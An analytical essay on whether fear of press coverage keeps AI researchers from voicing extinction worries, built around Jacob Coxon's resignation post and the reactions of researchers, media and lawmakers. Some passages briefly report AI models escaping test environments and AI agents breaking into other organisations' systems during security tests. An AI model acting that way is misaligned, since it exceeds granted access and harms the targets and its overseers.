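Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said he heard the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces the passage.

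Coxon's testimony has limits. He named nobody, and he wanted readers to believe the danger was greater than companies admitted. The people he described may have wanted to sound sensible to investors, customers or colleagues, and would then have chosen their words carefully even for a reporter who quoted them accurately. They were also still talking to the press, so if Coxon was right, they had softened their concerns but not gone silent.

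Three current Anthropic researchers soon supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

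Not all the researchers who spoke out were Anthropic staff. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had just joined the company's board and its safety committee. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die, Axios reported. The Next Web's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic supported the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that by 12 September other researchers were telling NPR that safety was falling behind.

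By then Coxon's post had spread far beyond the people who usually follow AI. It had over 110 million views within days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post of 13 September, puts the figure at 169 million, about 28 times as many as Leike's. A view on X does not necessarily mean that anyone read the post, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Coxon's colleagues were expressing views that were already public, and the main change that week was that more people were listening. Axios noted that influential figures in AI had held Hubinger's position publicly for years, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called the news "not-at-all breaking".

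There are several explanations for the attention Coxon received. Coxon told Wired it was a matter of timing, after a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and adds that "fear sells". Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres and to research on cascades, in which people come to believe a claim partly because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

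The consequences of speaking out are very hard for a researcher to predict. Two people resigned from the same company over safety, seven months apart. One resignation drew about a million views and the other well over a hundred million. A researcher might be willing to accept the smaller amount of attention but not the larger.

### Gaffe, sales pitch or plot

Some people called Hubinger's post a blunder or a piece of marketing, but they could not blame a reporter for it because he had written it himself. The Next Web stressed that nobody had leaked his words or taken them out of context. Readers could still misunderstand them. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Axios explained that within a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders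 hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety predict a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

Hubinger then qualified his statement, without retracting it, by adding that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* included this qualification, as did some hostile commentators, but Axios left it out of its article on the extinction debate. Researchers complain about this kind of omission, though this one was mild because Axios did specify superintelligence.

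Coxon received harsher coverage. Gizmodo nicknamed him the "AI Doomlord" and suggested that his most famous sentence was best read beside a campfire with a torch under one's chin. A commentary in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the whole affair "an op" and Coxon a "political operative". It cited his short time at Anthropic, an old association with a British campaign group and how quickly others shared his post.

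On the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that insiders who talk of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Although the article was skeptical of these warnings, the magazine illustrated it with a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

Coxon had expected to be accused of marketing and denied it in his original post. The next day, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, which weakens this defence a little, although he had accused OpenAI of irresponsibility too.

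*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes a broader case against the theory that warnings about AI risk are marketing. Many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and experts with no stake in the industry are also worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This makes it implausible that companies invented the concern to sell products. It doesn't show why a particular employee speaks out at a particular time, but critics who suspect marketing would need evidence about that employee, beyond the company's commercial interest.

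None of this stopped Coxon from speaking publicly. He had wanted a newspaper to carry his warning, having given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and he went on to speak to Axios, Wired and Time. He told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives say in public. Asked about his plans, he mentioned independent commentary as a possible career. Fame was useful for that, but the same week might have been much more damaging for a researcher who hoped to return to a laboratory.

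### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not disown its researchers' concerns. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about unprecedented risks. It also wanted AI developers to find a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo.

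Amodei seems to have been more guarded on television. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares of MIRI, describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, insisting that his concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In 2025, Amodei had told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

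If Soares describes the exchange fairly, it looks like the careful phrasing Coxon had complained about. But Soares was attacking Anthropic, and Amodei may have been answering a narrower question than the one behind his 25%. A chief executive about to sell shares also has to consider investors and lawyers as well as headlines. Coxon rejected Amodei's account of his views almost immediately. He was correcting his former employer, whereas the complaint about the press is that journalists misrepresent researchers.

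The three employees who supported Coxon took some precautions. All of them wrote on X, where they controlled the wording, and Marks wrote that he was posting in a personal capacity. That disclaimer protects a speaker from an employer but does nothing to prevent a bad headline. Their openness is also weak evidence about other companies, whose staff may face stricter contracts or less sympathetic managers.

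More attention of this kind might end Anthropic's tolerance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that week that the labs were "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI, which gives them a reason to require staff to get approval before posting.

### Researchers with other priorities

The alarm also led experts to say publicly that people were worrying about the wrong thing. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the University of Washington's press office asked five of the university's researchers about that summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, was somewhat alarmed because companies were running complex systems without standard safeguards and auditing. She said such results don't surprise security experts but "are sensationalized as AI risk".

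Her colleagues disagreed with her and with one another. Ryan Calo, a law professor, found the timing suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as frightening as Anthropic's, though he was still concerned by the behaviour. Noah Smith, a computer scientist, complained that "we don't know enough about the cage the beast was in". Chirag Shah partly agreed with those who think the big laboratories use fear to distract people from present harms, but he also agreed with Hinton that the security threats are real.

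The security experts Hall consulted for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* also wanted tighter oversight and no panic. These people treated coverage they considered exaggerated as a reason to speak, as Kate Devlin and David Hogg had when the Reuters Institute interviewed them in 2019. However, Roesner and her colleagues were answering questions from their own university, which is among the safest kinds of interview.

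### Did companies and researchers keep disclosing?

The companies kept publishing embarrassing information. Between 30 July and 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Smith drew a calmer lesson from Anthropic's analysis, that the behaviour depended heavily on the tools and access the models had been given. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

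These reports show that frightening news coverage did not stop companies from disclosing, but they are weaker evidence about individual researchers. A company can have its lawyers approve each sentence, and it may have little choice about publishing. Nolan points out that both companies would have to tell investors about serious risks before selling shares. An engineer who wants to tell a reporter about an incident has no lawyers to check the wording and no obligation to speak.

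On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised another public statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. As with the pause letter, the signatories were too varied for the count to show how many of them feared extinction, though it does show that many people were willing to criticise Anthropic publicly.

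### The people missing from these cases

Public warnings can increase while deterrence gets worse. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe and 100 of them speak publicly. Then AI improves, coverage becomes more lurid, and 3,000 are worried and 200 speak. The number who speak has doubled, but the share of worried researchers who speak has fallen from 10% to under 7%. Nobody has the real figures. The cases since 2023 are evidence against deterrence strong enough to reduce the total amount of public speech, but they are compatible with a weaker effect that still keeps many researchers quiet.

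The people who spoke were also unusual. Coxon was leaving the industry, Hubinger and Marks led safety teams at a company that advertises its concern about safety, and Christiano had just joined a board. Their statements are a poor guide to what a doctoral student, or an engineer on a work visa, would have said with the same protection. Some silent researchers may share Hubinger's estimate, while others may agree with Roesner or have no firm opinion. Coxon said his colleagues were afraid in private, but he was describing only people he had worked with at two companies.

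These cases also don't show who decided not to speak after watching them. A researcher who drafted a post on 9 September and deleted it after seeing what was happening to Coxon would have left no trace, and would be indistinguishable from one who deleted a post because a manager advised caution.

A follow-up investigator could at least use the names on the signed letters to check whether early signatories of the pause letter whom the press ridiculed were less likely than the others to sign the later statements. Schneier, who signed the extinction statement, would count as a withdrawal in a similar study if he kept to his resolution.

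## Does the silence distort which views reach policymakers?

People disagree about whether policymakers hear too little about catastrophe, because worried researchers hold back, or too much, because a few outspoken people dominate the debate.

The case that policymakers hear too little from worried researchers rests partly on what researchers reportedly say in private. Jacob Coxon described senior colleagues who admitted their fear to one another but chose calmer words for the press, and David Krueger described a taboo that lasted for most of his time in the field. Lawmakers also know little about AI. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began briefing British legislators in 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly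 from using chatbots for simple tasks. Several told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. If worried researchers stay away while companies lobby, legislators will hear mostly about those benefits.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue the opposite, that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists shape the debate while the public hears little from the researchers who do most of the work. A 2023 editorial in Nature, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, objected that doomsday talk lets a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation about regulation. A senator who has met only the most famous people in the field could easily conclude that most AI researchers worry mainly about extinction.

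Both complaints could be true. Many worried researchers may keep quiet while the few who speak get far more attention than anyone else.

### How the two effects combine

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are worried about catastrophe and 60 are not. If a tenth of each group speaks to the press and reporters quote each speaker once, the public hears from four worried researchers and six others, so the worried share is 40%, the same as in the profession. The table shows what happens to that share if fear of bad coverage silences some researchers, or if reporters prefer alarming quotations.

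| Situation | Quotations from worried researchers | Quotations from others | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of each group speaks | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Half of the worried speakers drop out | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Half of the worried speakers drop out, and reporters quote the rest three times as often | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Half of the speakers in both groups drop out | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Nobody drops out, but reporters quote worried speakers three times as often | 12 | 6 | 67% |

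Each effect multiplies the ratio of worried to unworried quotations, which starts at four to six. Losing half the worried speakers cuts it to two to six, and quoting those who remain three times as often raises it to six to six. If reporters quoted them only twice as often, the two effects would cancel and the worried share would return to 40%.

In this example, half of all quotations come from worried researchers, which is more than representative coverage would give them. This doesn't show that nobody was deterred, because without deterrence their share would have been 67%. Making researchers less afraid to speak would therefore make the coverage less representative, unless reporters also changed their habits.

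The share of public voices that are worried can be correct and still mislead policymakers. When deterrence and extra attention cancel out, the public hears the right amount of worry, but from half as many people. If those people are the most alarmed, or have the least to lose, policymakers will get a poor idea of what a typical worried researcher thinks. The share also doesn't reflect how much researchers soften their views in public, since one who calls a 20% risk "worth watching" still counts as one worried voice.

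Reporters may favour some researchers by much more than a factor of three. In the Reuters Institute's 2019 study of 300 leading academics, the 16% with ties to industry received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. They had about nine times as many mentions per person as the other academics. Only 12 people had more than 30 mentions each, and two of them were philosophers rather than computer scientists.

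The Reuters Institute recorded where these academics worked but not what they thought about catastrophe, so its figures don't show whether the extra attention made coverage calmer or more alarming. It may have made coverage calmer, since O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. By September 2026, however, some of the most widely read warnings came from company staff, so the same preference for industry sources could now make coverage more alarming.

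### How many researchers are worried?

The example assumes that 40 in 100 researchers are worried. The real figure depends heavily on what one asks them.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the survey is less informative about company staff.

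The team asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with some answers in more than one. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. Existential risk was at 3.4%, below hype (5.1%) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). One respondent said they feared bad actors, armed forces and "profit-hungry corporations" rather than a rogue AI like Skynet.

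The 3.4% figure depends partly on the team's categories, which counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The three total 8.4%, but not everyone who mentioned alignment was thinking of extinction. The example answer for that category is about using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. Some of those worried about malicious use may also have had a catastrophe in mind, such as an engineered pandemic. Even on a generous count, most researchers in 2024 put something else first.

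Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction might still answer "misinformation" because it is already happening, and someone who never thinks about extinction may write 5% when a questionnaire asks for a number.

In 2023, AI Impacts, the research group behind Katja Grace's surveys, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) reports a median answer of about 5%.

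O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this approach treats researchers as if they could see the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation running the survey focuses on existential risk. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% is an accurate forecast, but they don't make the open question a better test of whether researchers take extinction seriously. Governments prepare for unlikely disasters, and a minister deciding whether to plan for a pandemic would not ask doctors only for their greatest worry.

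A simple probability also spreads easily. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its first survey, run in 2016, as the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. A list of 51 worries is harder to fit in a headline, which gives some support to the complaint that catastrophe gets more attention than researchers' other concerns.

A third approach is to ask whether people agree with general statements. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those emailed. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

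A researcher can consistently think that a risk deserves serious work and that people exaggerate it, much as Bruce Schneier did when he complained about coverage of the extinction statement. Researchers who hold both views have particular reason to fear a short interview, because a reporter who prints only half of what they think will make them sound like an alarmist or a sceptic. If they stay away, policymakers may wrongly conclude that the profession consists of two hostile camps.

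Field's sample is small, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in it came from a fellowship programme that also supported his study. A third of all respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. Field suggests this is partly because public debate often presents "cartoonish versions" of the concern, such as *Terminator*, but he did not test this. If he is right, coverage may reduce the number of researchers who become worried, before any of them has to decide whether to speak publicly.

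It is hard to tell from these surveys how much policymakers should hear about catastrophe. If coverage should match what researchers worry about most, the press was not obviously giving catastrophe too much space in 2024. Existential risk appeared in under 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected, close to the 3.4% of researchers who named it as their greatest worry. But a share of articles isn't directly comparable to a share of researchers, and a few prominent articles can reach more officials than hundreds of minor ones. If coverage should instead reflect the probabilities researchers give, even a 5% chance of losing humanity's future would justify far more than 3% of the attention.

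### How policymakers react to talk of catastrophe

Worried researchers may also soften their message because they expect officials, rather than reporters, to react badly. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people involved in policy on AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One interviewee thought that the phrase "global catastrophic risk" "scares" senior leaders and that officials who manage risk would find it "too far out". They suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead, as closer to the language officials already used.

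Another interviewee hoped that in three to five years they could tell a four-star general about their work on existential risk without being looked at "like I'm a doomsday prepper". These are only two people's views, from 2019 or 2020, but the reason they give for softening a warning would remain even if journalism improved. Changing the words does no harm if the official still understands how likely and how bad the outcome is. But a busy official could take "tail end" to mean that the problem can wait.

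Many officials are so busy that they may never have heard a warning about AI, even if researchers have been giving such warnings freely. The interviewee who feared being taken for a doomsday prepper also compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who have little time to think beyond the next task. García Martínez found the same in Britain, where members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituency work.

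Some politicians now raise AI risk themselves. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that other members asked about sensitive government data, AI-generated pornography and AI's energy use. Senator Ted Cruz used sensational language himself when he once asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity".

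Nate Soares's story about the elected official who was more worried than the experts at dinner is harder to interpret. Soares tells it in an essay on MIRI's work and adds that the official thought the danger could begin in as little as three years. If so, the experts' caution had not kept the official from learning about the risk. But it may have hidden how many experts agreed, which matters to a politician deciding whether it is safe to speak publicly.

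Soares admits that people have offered him another explanation, which is that elected officials tell supporters what they want to hear. He also describes politicians holding back. Some members of Congress praised his forthcoming book in private, but none of them would endorse it publicly when he wrote the essay in mid-2025. A journalist counting public statements would therefore have underestimated concern in Congress, though a politician risks very little by praising a book in private.

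People who share the same fears about AI disagree about whether softening the message helps in practice. Soares had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to say much more openly that AI could cause extinction. The governor vetoed the bill, and one of the drafters thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought politicians had seen the bill as an attempt to help established companies, because they wouldn't expect people who truly feared extinction to ask for annual reports. He concedes that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

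ControlAI's experience gives some support to speaking bluntly about extinction risk. The group begins its British campaign statement by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The legislators and staff who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

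This shows that the word was less toxic than political insiders had thought, but it shows less about what the signatories believe, because the statement reports only that others have warned of extinction. The signatories themselves say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation. García Martínez was also measuring her own campaign's success, and legislators who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who didn't.

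Other politicians still react badly to strong warnings. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after the warnings from Anthropic staff in September 2026. But the senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A researcher who heard this might well choose milder words at the next meeting. The Democrat would criticise Coxon only anonymously, so fear of being quoted was also limiting what politicians said.

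### Private meetings

A researcher who fears only misquotation can still talk to officials in private. Few people seem to have tried this in the first months after ChatGPT's release. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue between Akash and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Akash reports that the vast majority of the people he asked who worked on AI governance had never talked to congressional staff.

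Fear of the press is an unlikely explanation, since no reporter attends such meetings. These people may have thought that lobbying was someone else's job, or may not have known how to get an appointment. They worked on policy, so technical researchers had probably held even fewer of these meetings.

Private meetings can be very effective, even when their influence is invisible in press coverage. One policy specialist whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. He then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. He said the member did not really care about the issue or understand it.

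But private briefings still depend on what researchers say publicly. García Martínez found that if she simply told legislators AI could cause extinction, she had to prove it herself. So she showed them the 2023 extinction statement and let them read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. She also brought recent newspaper articles as a sign of public interest, and legislators often asked to keep them. If fear of bad coverage made scientists stop signing statements, her briefings would become less persuasive.

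The names can also suggest more agreement than there is, because a legislator reading the list can't tell which signatories, like Schneier, had reservations.

Companies have private access too, and more money. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count García Martínez quotes. Many presumably worked on other issues, such as tax and competition, but few academics have even one person to arrange their meetings. In September 2026 the heads of Nvidia, Meta and Tesla met President Donald Trump at the White House to discuss AI and then spoke to the media alongside him. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

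### Hearings and expert panels

A hearing usually produces a public record, which makes a misquotation easy to expose. Selection is still a problem because politicians choose the witnesses. As in the worked example, politicians can multiply one side's share as easily as reporters can.

Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026. The invited speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reports that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, and describes the Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums as sessions for technology executives.

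All three speakers were there to discuss the dangers of AI, so all three were probably worried about it. Senators who attended would have heard nothing to suggest that worried researchers were holding back, but they would have had little chance to hear from the many researchers with other priorities. Sanders had already held a public panel in April, at which American and Chinese researchers warned that AI threatened humanity's existence. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that the panel was livestreamed from the Capitol, so these researchers were willing to speak where any reporter could quote them.

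The 2023 forums were more varied than The Next Web's description suggests. One, on 6 December, was entirely about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, submitted a statement with a section on fears about "god-like AI" (Omaar, 2023). The think tank's founder, Robert Atkinson, later spoke at the roundtable where Crane asked about destruction. "I don't think it's going to kill us," he replied, though he wanted the government to pay for serious research on AI safety.

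The same organisation had therefore supplied the sceptical view both times. Politicians may return to familiar experts for the same reasons reporters do. Two events can't show how common this is, but comparing witness lists with a confidential survey of AI researchers could.

Campaigners can also influence who gets invited to testify. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the group's work with bringing about a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included Krueger, Tegmark and two people from ControlAI itself. Krueger's statement that extinction had long been a taboo topic therefore reached legislators partly because ControlAI had worked to get the subject on the agenda. A worried researcher without such support could be just as willing to testify but never be invited.

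In Britain, briefings have led to proposed legislation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 members of Parliament from three parties, that would create binding powers to deal with catastrophic risk from AI. The House of Commons had not considered it at the time. Only a small fraction of members had sponsored it, but the amendment suggests the subject can reach Parliament even if many researchers stay silent.

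### The International AI Safety Report

Scientists can advise governments through an official assessment without giving interviews. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the main example for AI. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the 2025 edition in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. In the passage García Martínez quotes, Kyle used it to argue that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He added that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs.

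The concern had therefore reached a senior minister in terms strong enough that he repeated it in public. This suggests that officials can hear about catastrophic risks without individual researchers speaking to the press. It doesn't show whether the report's authors had softened their views, as some contributors to climate assessments believed their own groups had. Interviewing the authors confidentially and comparing their answers with the published text would help settle this.

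Less alarmed researchers also have a better chance of being heard in written assessments than in newspapers, because a long document has room for caveats and for risks other than extinction. But few legislators have the time or staff to read one, and García Martínez doubts that they can search through technical papers themselves. Most will therefore learn what an assessment contains from a minister, a lobbyist, a campaigner or the press.
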